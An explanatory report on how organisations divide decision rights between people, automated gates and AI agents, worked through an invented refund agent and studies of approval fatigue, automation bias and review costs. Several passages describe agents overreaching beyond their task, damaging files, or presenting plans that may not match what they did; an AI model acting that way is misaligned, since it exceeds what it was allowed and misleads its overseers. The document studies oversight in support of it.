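# How organisations share control between people and automated checks when AI agents make decisions

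## What does it mean for people and automated checks to share control?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to take several steps towards a goal. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, while an agent can look up the order, decide whether the customer qualifies and send the money. Definitions differ on borderline cases. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that no consensus exists and counts systems as agents if they can do some planning, deciding and acting independently. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) reported that 82% of executives planned to adopt agents within one to three years.

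Organisations let AI agents act without prior human review mostly because there are too many actions to review. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "impractical at scale". Take an invented retailer whose agent handles 600 refund requests an hour. If an employee needs three minutes to read a request and check the order, reviewing them all would take 30 employees working without a break, and the agent would no longer replace the refund department as intended.

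Some companies already let agents handle part of their work without human involvement. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, gave its internal IT requests to an agent. The agent now closes about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos says it saves $121,000 a year in licence costs. However, Dayos also sells the platform the agent runs on, and the case study gives no error rate, so the figures show that the arrangement is workable but give little evidence of how well it works.

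Applying the Dayos model to refunds would require a check by someone or something other than the person who benefits. In the model's easy tier, the employee who asked for help confirms that the fix worked. An employee who is still locked out of an account has every reason to complain, but a customer who wrongly receives $40 has no reason to report the mistake.

In an ordinary refund department, employees do much of that checking in their heads. The World Economic Forum's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* (2026) argues that employees bring judgement, caution and a personal stake, but agents bring none of these by default, so the organisation must supply them from outside. A good agent may reason carefully about a claim, but it has no job to lose. Shared control, in which people and automated systems can each start, block, change or stop the same actions, is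 a way to supply what the agent lacks.

### Rights, owners and checks

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given kind of decision within stated limits. For example, a shop assistant may have the right to refund up to $50 without calling the manager. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how such authority passes through a company. The board sets strategy, managers turn it into rules, and front-line staff apply the rules, using discretion where the rules don't cover a case. The automated systems considered in that paper, such as loan-scoring models, removed discretion from front-line decisions. Agents bring some of it back because, as *AI Agents in Action* (World Economic Forum, 2026) points out, they can interpret context and choose a next step in situations that nobody fully specified beforehand. A retailer that uses an agent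 therefore has to decide how much discretion to give it.

An agent's ability to take an action is separate from its authority to take it. The payment software may be able to refund $5,000 on the agent's instruction, but the retailer decides whether the agent is allowed to do so. In the World Economic Forum's experience, organisations usually understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should have permission to do.

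An agent also needs an accountable owner, a named person who answers for its actions and results. At the retailer, this might be the head of customer service. In another of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore has a "use case owner" who stays accountable for the responsible use of a report-writing system, although a separate team designs and monitors it.

The owner cannot watch 600 requests an hour either, so relies on system-level checks, which are safeguards built into the surrounding organisation or software rather than into the agent or one reviewer's attention. If the retailer writes "never refund more than $200" into the agent's instructions, the agent may misread the limit or lose track of it. A payment system that rejects anything above $200 enforces the limit even then. IMDA recommends considering safeguards like this one, especially for higher-risk actions, but accepts that a check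 that uses an AI model can work best where fixed rules cannot capture the risk, as with harmful content.

Two kinds of system-level check come up often. A gate runs before an action and can block it. A feedback loop measures the results of actions and uses them to change or stop later ones. For example, a gate can block the first improper refund an agent tries to issue, whereas a feedback loop has nothing to measure until some refunds have gone out.

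### Clerks and thermostats

Both ideas are much older than AI. Under a common bank rule, one clerk enters a payment and another approves it, so neither can send money alone. A thief then needs an accomplice, and a mistake goes through only if both clerks miss it. Accountants call this principle separation of duties, which means that no single actor may both start and approve a consequential action.

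The Bank of England in the 1780s illustrates the pressures that produce such rules. Murphy (2016), in *The Bank of England and the Genesis of Modern Management*, draws on the reports of three directors who inspected the Bank from 1783, after a war and amid accusations of corruption in the public finances. The Bank had 321 permanent clerks, most of them in specialised roles, with seniors supervising juniors. By one estimate it had discounted 137,000 bills of exchange in 1782 (bought promises of payment before they fell due), and each needed entries in two accounts. The court of directors met weekly and could not have inspected some 2,600 bills a week one by one, so control had to depend on how the clerks' tasks fitted together. The inspectors made recommendations on security as well as efficiency.

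Segregation of duties, once a matter for inspectors, is now routine. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the manual for federal managers from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, lists it among the common types of control, alongside authorisation of transactions and restrictions on access. The current edition emphasises preventive controls, such as gates, which stop an error before it happens, over controls that detect it later. Segregation of duties assumes that the two actors will not make the same mistake. That assumption needs checking with AI, because many of an organisation's agents may run on the same underlying model, and the World Economic Forum warns that one weakness in the model can spread to all of them at once.

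A thermostat is a simple feedback loop. It measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off without anyone standing by. It has two limitations that more complex loops share: it acts only after the room has cooled, and it corrects only the temperature it measures. If it is mounted above a radiator, it will keep that patch of wall at 20 degrees while the rest of the room stays cold.

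### What an agent can do and how freely it decides

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May. By October the government was reviewing its frameworks again to account for more autonomous agents, so the details may change, but the basic distinction between an agent's action-space and its autonomy should last longer. Action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and the permissions attached to them. Autonomy is the degree to which an agent can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

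In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make independently of an agent's capability. Their example of an agent with low capability but high autonomy is one that has access only to a calculator and processes large volumes of sums in the background without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback is the reverse case. Similarly, the refund agent could have a small action-space (read orders, refund the original card) and still use its own judgement about every claim, or it could have access to the whole customer database and follow a fixed script.

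IMDA divides human involvement into four degrees. The right-hand column below applies them to the retailer, assuming that each request takes the agent four actions.

| Degree | What the person does | Approvals an hour at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | 2,400 |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over or pause the work at any time | 300, if the agent proposes only the refunds that customers deserve |
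| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | Only the refunds above that amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing beforehand, but may audit afterwards | None |

The scale from Singapore's IMDA draws on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA's scale has no counterpart to the consultant, who gives the agent feedback and direction but may have no way to take over the work. The two scales also differ at the lowest level, where the paper's operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, while IMDA's human approves what the agent proposes. For a job like refunds, approving hundreds of proposals is much duller than doing the work with assistance, and probably harder to do well.

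Two common phrases only partly match the table. "Human in the loop" means that a person must approve an action before it happens. "Human on the loop" means that the system acts without approval while a person watches and can step in. Neither phrase describes an auditor who reads last week's refunds. It makes more sense to assign a degree to a type of action, as Dayos did with its tickets, than to a whole agent. The retailer can let the agent pay $40 on its own and still require a person's approval for $400.

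### Four controls on the refund agent

Singapore announced a testing guide for agents in October 2026, and the headline of AsiaOne's report, *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), states the main point. For example, the retailer's head of customer service puts four controls on the agent: a permission limit, a gate, a spending breaker and a human reviewer.

The permission limit is built into the payment system, which rejects any refund above $200 from the agent and sends money only to the card that paid for the order. Larger claims go to a person, a step called escalation. If the agent misplaces a decimal point and turns $40 into $4,000, the payment fails. A real payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in IMDA's case studies, has a similar limit. The human resources director authorises a maximum total transfer before each monthly run, and the hardware blocks anything outside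 the authorised terms. The retailer's limit, however, applies to each refund rather than to the total, and it doesn't test whether the customer deserves the money. An agent that paid $200 on every request would stay within the limit while spending $120,000 an hour, ten times the normal payout.

So the retailer adds a gate that compares each proposed refund with the company's records. It checks that the order exists, that the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel, that the customer hasn't already had a refund for the item, and that the amount is no higher than the price paid. These checks block duplicate claims, invented orders and the $200 payment for a $40 shirt. They can't catch problems that the records don't show. For example, if a customer returns an old pair of shoes in place of the new pair, the parcel still scans as normal. The gate will also delay refunds to some honest customers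 when the warehouse forgets to scan their parcels.

The spending breaker is a circuit breaker, an automatic rule that halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit. It adds up payouts from the start of each hour and stops the agent at $18,000, which is 1.5 times the normal hourly total. Suppose that at the start of an hour a fault makes the agent approve every claim, and faulty records let them all through the gate. The agent then pays out $400 a minute, and the breaker trips after 45 minutes. By then $9,000 has gone to bad claims, but the breaker has limited the loss without anyone having to watch. It doesn't catch smaller errors that continue for a long time. If the agent wrongly pays 30 of the 300 bad claims each hour, hourly payouts rise to only $13,200 and the breaker never trips. If the agent runs around the clock, those errors cost $28,800 a day.

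A human reviewer is useful here if the retailer uses the reviewer's time sensibly. At three minutes a case, one person can review 20 of the 600 cases that arrive each hour. A person can spot a photograph that shows a different product, or the same story in six claims from six names. If the reviewer checks only refunds above $200, the retailer will learn nothing about a leak made up of $40 payments. A random sample of 20 from that hour's 330 paid refunds has roughly an 85% chance of turning up at least one of the 30 bad ones, if the reviewer recognises a bad one on sight. That assumption is optimistic, because attention declines over many routine approvals (approval fatigue). Checking the sample recovers very little money, but the owner can learn from it that something is wrong.

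As described, all four controls check only money going out, so they would miss an agent that wrongly refused refunds to 100 customers an hour. The permission limit and the gate would have no payment to block. Payouts would drop to $8,000, well below the breaker's ceiling, and a reviewer who samples paid refunds would not see the refusals. To catch this error, the retailer would need a breaker that also trips when payouts fall too low and a reviewer who also reads refusals.

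## How well does human review of individual decisions work?

The retailer's 85% chance of noticing a leak in its refunds depended on the generous assumption that the reviewer recognises a bad refund on sight. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested something close to that assumption on Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user's permission before it acted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people's answers to those prompts with the decisions of a classifier, an AI model that judges each proposed action and blocks the ones that look dangerous.

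### What 1,053 testers let through

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

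The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. The testers also did worse later in sessions, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

That decline looks like approval fatigue. But fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may not have understood what they were reading, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage.

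The second possibility is one reason not to apply the 13.6% directly to refunds. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they judged only commands in a coding session. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result while announcing that the product would become the default. It gives no false-alarm rate for either side of the comparison, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The drop from 17% to 5% also needs careful interpretation because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The two figures therefore come from different people, and those who click quickly may get through more prompts.

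Anthropic also used an AI model to grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

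Reviewers did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant over an imaginary day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and approved 94.1% of the actions that the task needed. They approved 21% of requests to post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% of requests to phone the airport and confirm the flight. Some of those phone call approvals may not have been mistakes, since many travellers would want the call.

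Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They read plain descriptions instead of commands, they saw only 18 requests, and more than a third of those requests were out of bounds. The high share of out-of-bounds requests probably matters a good deal. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments on X-ray baggage screening in which people find a smaller share of the targets when only 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. They also become quicker to answer that nothing is there. At the retailer, 30 of each hour's 330 paid refunds are bad, or about 9%, which is between those two rates.

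The retailer's chance of noticing the leak is lower at the detection rates found in the two experiments. If its reviewer catches 13.6% of the bad refunds in a sample of 20, the chance in a given hour falls from 85% to about 22%. At Yan's rate of 59.6%, it falls to about 67%.

### Commands and plans

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate isn't a failure in itself. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval before starting work, so they are clearly willing to say no to the agent, even though they rarely reject individual commands.

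People may engage more with plans than with commands because a plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and concerns something they have an opinion about. A command is one step among dozens, and its meaning may depend on earlier steps. However, a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% figure shows that people engage with plans but doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would catch.

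Many users turn off some or all command prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

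A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that an agent should be given more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If the retailer's staff have approved 5,000 refunds in a row, the head of customer service should find out how many they actually read before raising the agent's limit.

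Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each step and instead watching for moments to intervene. On that basis, it argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action.

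The interpretation is plausible, but the data can't show that people interrupt at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Much of this is ordinary steering, and experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more of it.

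Developers also seem to prefer making fewer, larger decisions. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers did much of their supervision during planning so that they would need to do less later. They may then trust the plan too much. Participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. People who approve a sound plan still need a way to check whether the agent followed it.

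For refunds, the closest equivalent to a plan is a rule, such as refunding any item under $30 without waiting for the return. If the agent proposed this rule, a manager could spend an hour checking last month's claims and working out who might abuse it, and the decision would then apply to thousands of payments. The evidence from coding suggests that reviewing the rule is a better use of a manager's attention than approving each payment, although nobody seems to have tested this for refunds.

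### Twenty reviewers for 600 refunds

Even a very good reviewer needs time to check each decision. Suppose the agent collects the order, the photographs and the customer's history, so that checking a request takes two minutes instead of the three an employee would need from scratch. At 600 requests an hour, reviewers would have 1,200 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy 20 people working without breaks. If the agent runs around the clock, keeping 20 reviewers working at all times takes 84 employees on 40-hour weeks.

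The retailer could review only the 330 refunds that the agent would pay, which would take 11 reviewers, but then nobody would see the wrongful refusals. If each reviewer costs $25 an hour, the 11 cost $275 an hour. The 30 bad refunds are worth $1,200, so the reviewers have to catch at least 23% of them to cover their wages. The retailer would lose money on review at the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught, and would come out about $440 an hour ahead at Yan's 59.6%.

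Reviewers face more pressure when an agent makes work faster to produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The measure of output was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

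By the end of the period, the volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of human reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

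If the retailer's volumes changed in the same proportions, 30 reviewers would have 1,860 requests to review an hour, and the time for each would fall from two minutes to 58 seconds without anyone having decided to reduce it.

It is less clear whether this harmed the company. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate at which they merged new ones. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reversals are a coarse measure that can miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. It is also possible that many of the lost comments hadn't been preventing much harm. The data can't show which explanation is right, and they come from one company with unusually generous AI budgets. In either case, it makes sense for organisations to set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which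 changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that nobody reads any more.

### Automation bias

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make a related point about AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026): the more the system does, the less practice its overseers get, and the less prepared they are when they have to take over.

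Aviation researchers named the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny automation bias. It leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by approving a refund because the agent recommended it, even though the photograph shows the wrong shoes. An error of omission would be failing to investigate a suspicious account because the agent hadn't flagged it.

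*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a stricter way to measure automation bias than counting bad approvals. It counts the cases where a person first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer. Anthropic's experiment had no first judgement to compare against, so its 86.4% miss rate also includes errors caused by haste, fatigue and inability to read the command.

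In a well-known test on mammograms, wrong suggestions attributed to an AI system made even very experienced radiologists much less accurate. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 images with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

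Later experiments have found the same tendency in other tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice improved the chance of a right decision by a factor of ten, while wrong advice made accuracy worse than it was without AI. AI advice that is usually right can therefore improve the average result while making the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

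Automation bias is not universal, however. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. The four without all tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and studies that did find bias in such experts had much weaker evidence. Many of the stronger results came from online workers who had little knowledge of the task and no stake in it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (January 2026) also reports a clinical trial in which physicians' notes looked much the same whether or not they had the chatbot's assessment. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial didn't plant errors, so it provides little evidence about whether the physicians would have caught one.

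Knowing their job should help refund reviewers. But if approving takes one click and rejecting means writing a justification and answering an angry customer, they may let errors stand, like the people in the labelling experiment who did so because corrections took a lot of work. The retailer could at least make the two choices equally easy.

### What might keep reviewers effective

Defenders of human review can fairly reply that much of this evidence concerns review under bad conditions. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that overseers need to know what a system can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to step in before the damage is done. Organisations often make people responsible for oversight without giving them what they need to do it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system for recovering welfare payments, staff were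 formally responsible for checking debt notices. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) reports that many processed the notices without proper review while working to targets that put volume before accuracy.

The most obvious improvement is to ask people about fewer and more important decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for this. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have named fatigue as a core weakness of approval prompts. Security is another reason to ask less often, since Google DeepMind expects attackers to try to tire reviewers. At the retailer, a fraudster might send in hundreds of dull, valid-looking claims before the false ones.

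But people don't necessarily review prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. Yan also tested a version in which 35 participants set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. However, they approved 66.8% of the out-of-bounds actions they saw, compared with 40.3% among people who had to approve everything. Overall, this version blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. Some of these participants were recruited in a later round that filled only this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises a comparison of oversight strategies in which the strategy had more effect on which problematic actions users came across than on whether they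 could correct them.

The evidence is better for giving reviewers more information and the time to read it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens. In one example, the user wants to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent has copied the raw invoices into the attachment. The request to send it to the approved auditor looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

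| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

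Most of the improvement came with the extra information, and decisions took about twice as long. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the plausible range for that difference includes zero. Participants also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, which at the retailer would mean more honest customers waiting for their money. Better screens don't help with everything. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's steps and found that it increased users' confidence, especially when they were wrong.

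Reviewers can also decide before they see the machine's answer. The EDPS recommends considering this, and some radiology departments already encourage it. It should make reviewers less likely to follow a wrong recommendation, and it provides the independent first judgement needed to measure automation bias. But the agent then saves the reviewer little work, so a review at the retailer would go back to something like three minutes. Adding a second reviewer who judges each case separately would double the staff again. Both measures make more sense for a $400 refund than for a $40 one.

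A cheaper method is to plant test cases among real ones. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into the X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets less rare, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and lets the airport measure each screener's performance. It is harder to establish whether it also improves detection of real threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a set of four experiments from January 2026, found that planted cases helped people detect rare targets. It also examined whether the benefit carries over to targets that look different from the planted ones.

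The retailer could copy the method with little extra work. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each case gets through 240 in an eight-hour day. If one in 20 is a planted bad claim, the reviewer sees 12 a day, which takes 24 minutes, and 60 in a working week. Someone who catches 45 of the 60 has a miss rate of about 25%, give or take 11 percentage points. The retailer can then use that rate in the sampling calculation instead of assuming a perfect reviewer. The planted claims must be as hard to spot as the real bad ones, or the measured miss rate will be too low.

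They also make it easier to interpret override rates, the share of the agent's decisions that reviewers reverse. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. On its own, that figure could mean the system is excellent or the officers were accepting its recommendations without thinking. At the retailer, where about 9% of proposed payments are bad, reviewers who reject only 3% of payments must be missing at least two-thirds of the bad ones. But the retailer can only know the 9% figure from planted cases, audits or some other independent check.

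Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking override patterns and rotating reviewers before their attention fades, though theirs is a position paper, not a trial. Response times are also useful, because a reviewer who approves refunds in eight seconds can't be comparing photographs. A slow response is much weaker evidence of a careful check. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected what an agent had produced, but never generated the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they were about as confident on the tasks where they missed the most. For refunds, that evidence is often the warehouse photograph, so recording whether the reviewer opened it is more useful than recording how long the case stayed on the screen.

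## When should a person, a machine or both hold the right to decide?

Reviewing a $400 refund takes about as long as reviewing a $40 one, but catching a mistake on the larger refund saves ten times as much. Below some amount, therefore, a review probably costs more than it saves, and the retailer does better to accept an occasional loss.

That amount depends on c, the cost of a review; e, the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong; and q, the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one. If a wrong decision loses L dollars, unreviewed decisions cost e × L each on average. With review, the retailer pays c and still loses e × (1 − q) × L to the mistakes that the reviewer misses. The review therefore saves e × q × L, and it pays when the loss from a wrong decision exceeds this threshold:

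L\* = c / (e × q)

Suppose a review costs $1 and the agent is wrong 1% of the time. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors, about the rate in Yan's experiment, is worth paying when a mistake would lose more than about $167. At 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's testers, the threshold rises to about $735. The agent can't refund more than $200, so having reviewers like those testers check its refunds would cost more than it saved.

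The refund agent is currently worse than that. About 9% of its payments are bad and a two-minute review costs 83 cents, so the two thresholds are about $15 and $67. A typical $40 refund falls between them. If the retailer cut the agent's error rate to 1%, both thresholds would rise ninefold and most reviews would no longer be worthwhile.

Factories have used a version of this rule for decades. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes the statistician W. Edwards Deming's version, which is to inspect every item if the share of defective items exceeds the cost of an inspection divided by the cost of a defect, and otherwise to inspect none. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent $0.30 testing each circuit to avoid a $30 repair, although only 15 circuits in 100,000 were defective. The tests wasted almost $18 per television. In another, a department store could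 check a transaction for $0.25 or pay $500 to correct a mistake later. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked them all.

Deming's rule assumes that inspectors catch every defect. If the store's checkers caught only 13.6% of the mistakes, checking would save money only if a mistake cost more than $1,800. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) allows for imperfect reviewers and derives a condition equivalent to the one above for software that reads invoices and bank statements. One result is that no single confidence threshold suits every field on an invoice, because a wrong total does more damage than a misspelt street.

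The same reasoning applies to individual cases when the retailer can estimate how likely each one is to be wrong. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this the standard cost-loss model. A case with a 30% chance of error is worth reviewing if the review costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%. When reviewers are scarce, they should start with the cases where they expect to save the most. They should check a $40 claim with a 20% chance of being wrong before a $150 claim with a 2% chance, because the expected loss is $8 on the first and $3 on the second.

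### What the cost rule leaves out

The formula counts the bad payments that reviewers stop but not the good ones they block. Yan's participants blocked 5.9% of the actions that their task needed. If refund reviewers blocked good payments at the same rate and the agent were wrong 1% of the time, out of 1,000 payments they would stop six of the ten bad ones and block 58 of the good ones. If each wrongful refusal cost the retailer $10 in complaints and lost business, the threshold would rise from $167 to about $264.

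*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes these errors in the cost of review. It also proves that handing cases to a reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often on those cases than the system. Here the reviewers would be right about 94% of the time and the agent 99%, so reviewing everything would produce more wrong decisions. Reviewing everything could still save money if a bad payment cost much more than a wrongful refusal.

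Review also makes customers wait, and the wait can grow suddenly. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models reviewers as a team serving a queue. If claims arrive at random, customers wait nearly five times as long on average when the team is busy 95% of the time as when it is busy 80% of the time. At 100% the queue grows without limit, so the 20 reviewers who could just handle 600 requests an hour on paper would keep falling further behind.

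In the same model, reviewers who minimise total costs check less when the queue is long, because every minute spent on one case delays all the others. In one calculation, risky cases became more common, the queue grew, and the chance of error needed to justify a check rose from about 11% to 33%. A refund department might face this after Christmas, when it could receive more claims and a larger share of unusual ones.

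Another problem is that the rule treats a hundred losses of $40 as equal to one loss of $4,000, and assumes that money can compensate for either. The retailer can try to recover a mistaken refund, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that automated policy can handle low-risk, reversible actions while people review irreversible, novel or high-impact ones. It also recommends limiting each reviewer's workload and having the system slow down or pause low-priority agents when the work exceeds that limit.

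Errors can also spread if the agent uses its past decisions as precedents, because one wrong refund that nobody reviewed makes the next more likely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a cost calculation by making the expected harm per unreviewed action rise with the share of actions that go unreviewed. Partial review can then be the cheapest policy, whereas without the effect it is cheapest to review everything or nothing, as in Deming's rule. In an example where the basic harm from an action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

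The rule also doesn't account for who bears the errors. A wrongful refusal of $40 may only annoy one customer but deprive another of a week's bus fares. If the agent misreads photographs from older phones, customers with little money could receive most of the wrongful refusals even while its average error rate looks excellent. The $10 average cost of a refusal doesn't measure fairness, so the retailer would have to measure errors separately for different groups and decide what it will tolerate.

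Finally, q depends partly on how hard the reviewer looks, which depends on how many errors the reviewer expects. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this choice. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten and missing it adds 600 minutes of later work, checking is worth the time only while more than about 0.85% of the AI's drafts are wrong. Above that rate, a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, because a well-informed reviewer responds by checking less.

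Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer is badly informed, using an AI model to check figures in draft briefs written by another AI. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment doesn't directly show how people behave, but economists have long studied the same problem in human organisations, where people who expect their input not to matter have less reason to look.

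### Formal and real authority

A customer service manager who must approve every unusual refund but has no time to read the claims will mostly approve what the staff suggest. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The manager has formal authority, but the staff have most of the real authority because they have the information.

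In the model, a manager and an employee must choose among several options that look alike at first, such as ways to settle an unusual complaint. The option that is best for the company may not be best for the employee, and some options are so bad that neither person would pick one at random. Each can put effort into investigating, and then learns either what every option is worth or nothing.

Let M be the chance that the manager learns the answer and H the chance that the employee does. Set the value of the company's best option at 1, and let α be the value to the company of the employee's favourite. If the manager keeps the right to decide, the company can expect:

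M + (1 − M) × H × α

The first term covers the cases where the manager knows enough to choose. The second covers the cases where only the employee does, and the manager approves the employee's suggestion because it is better than doing nothing.

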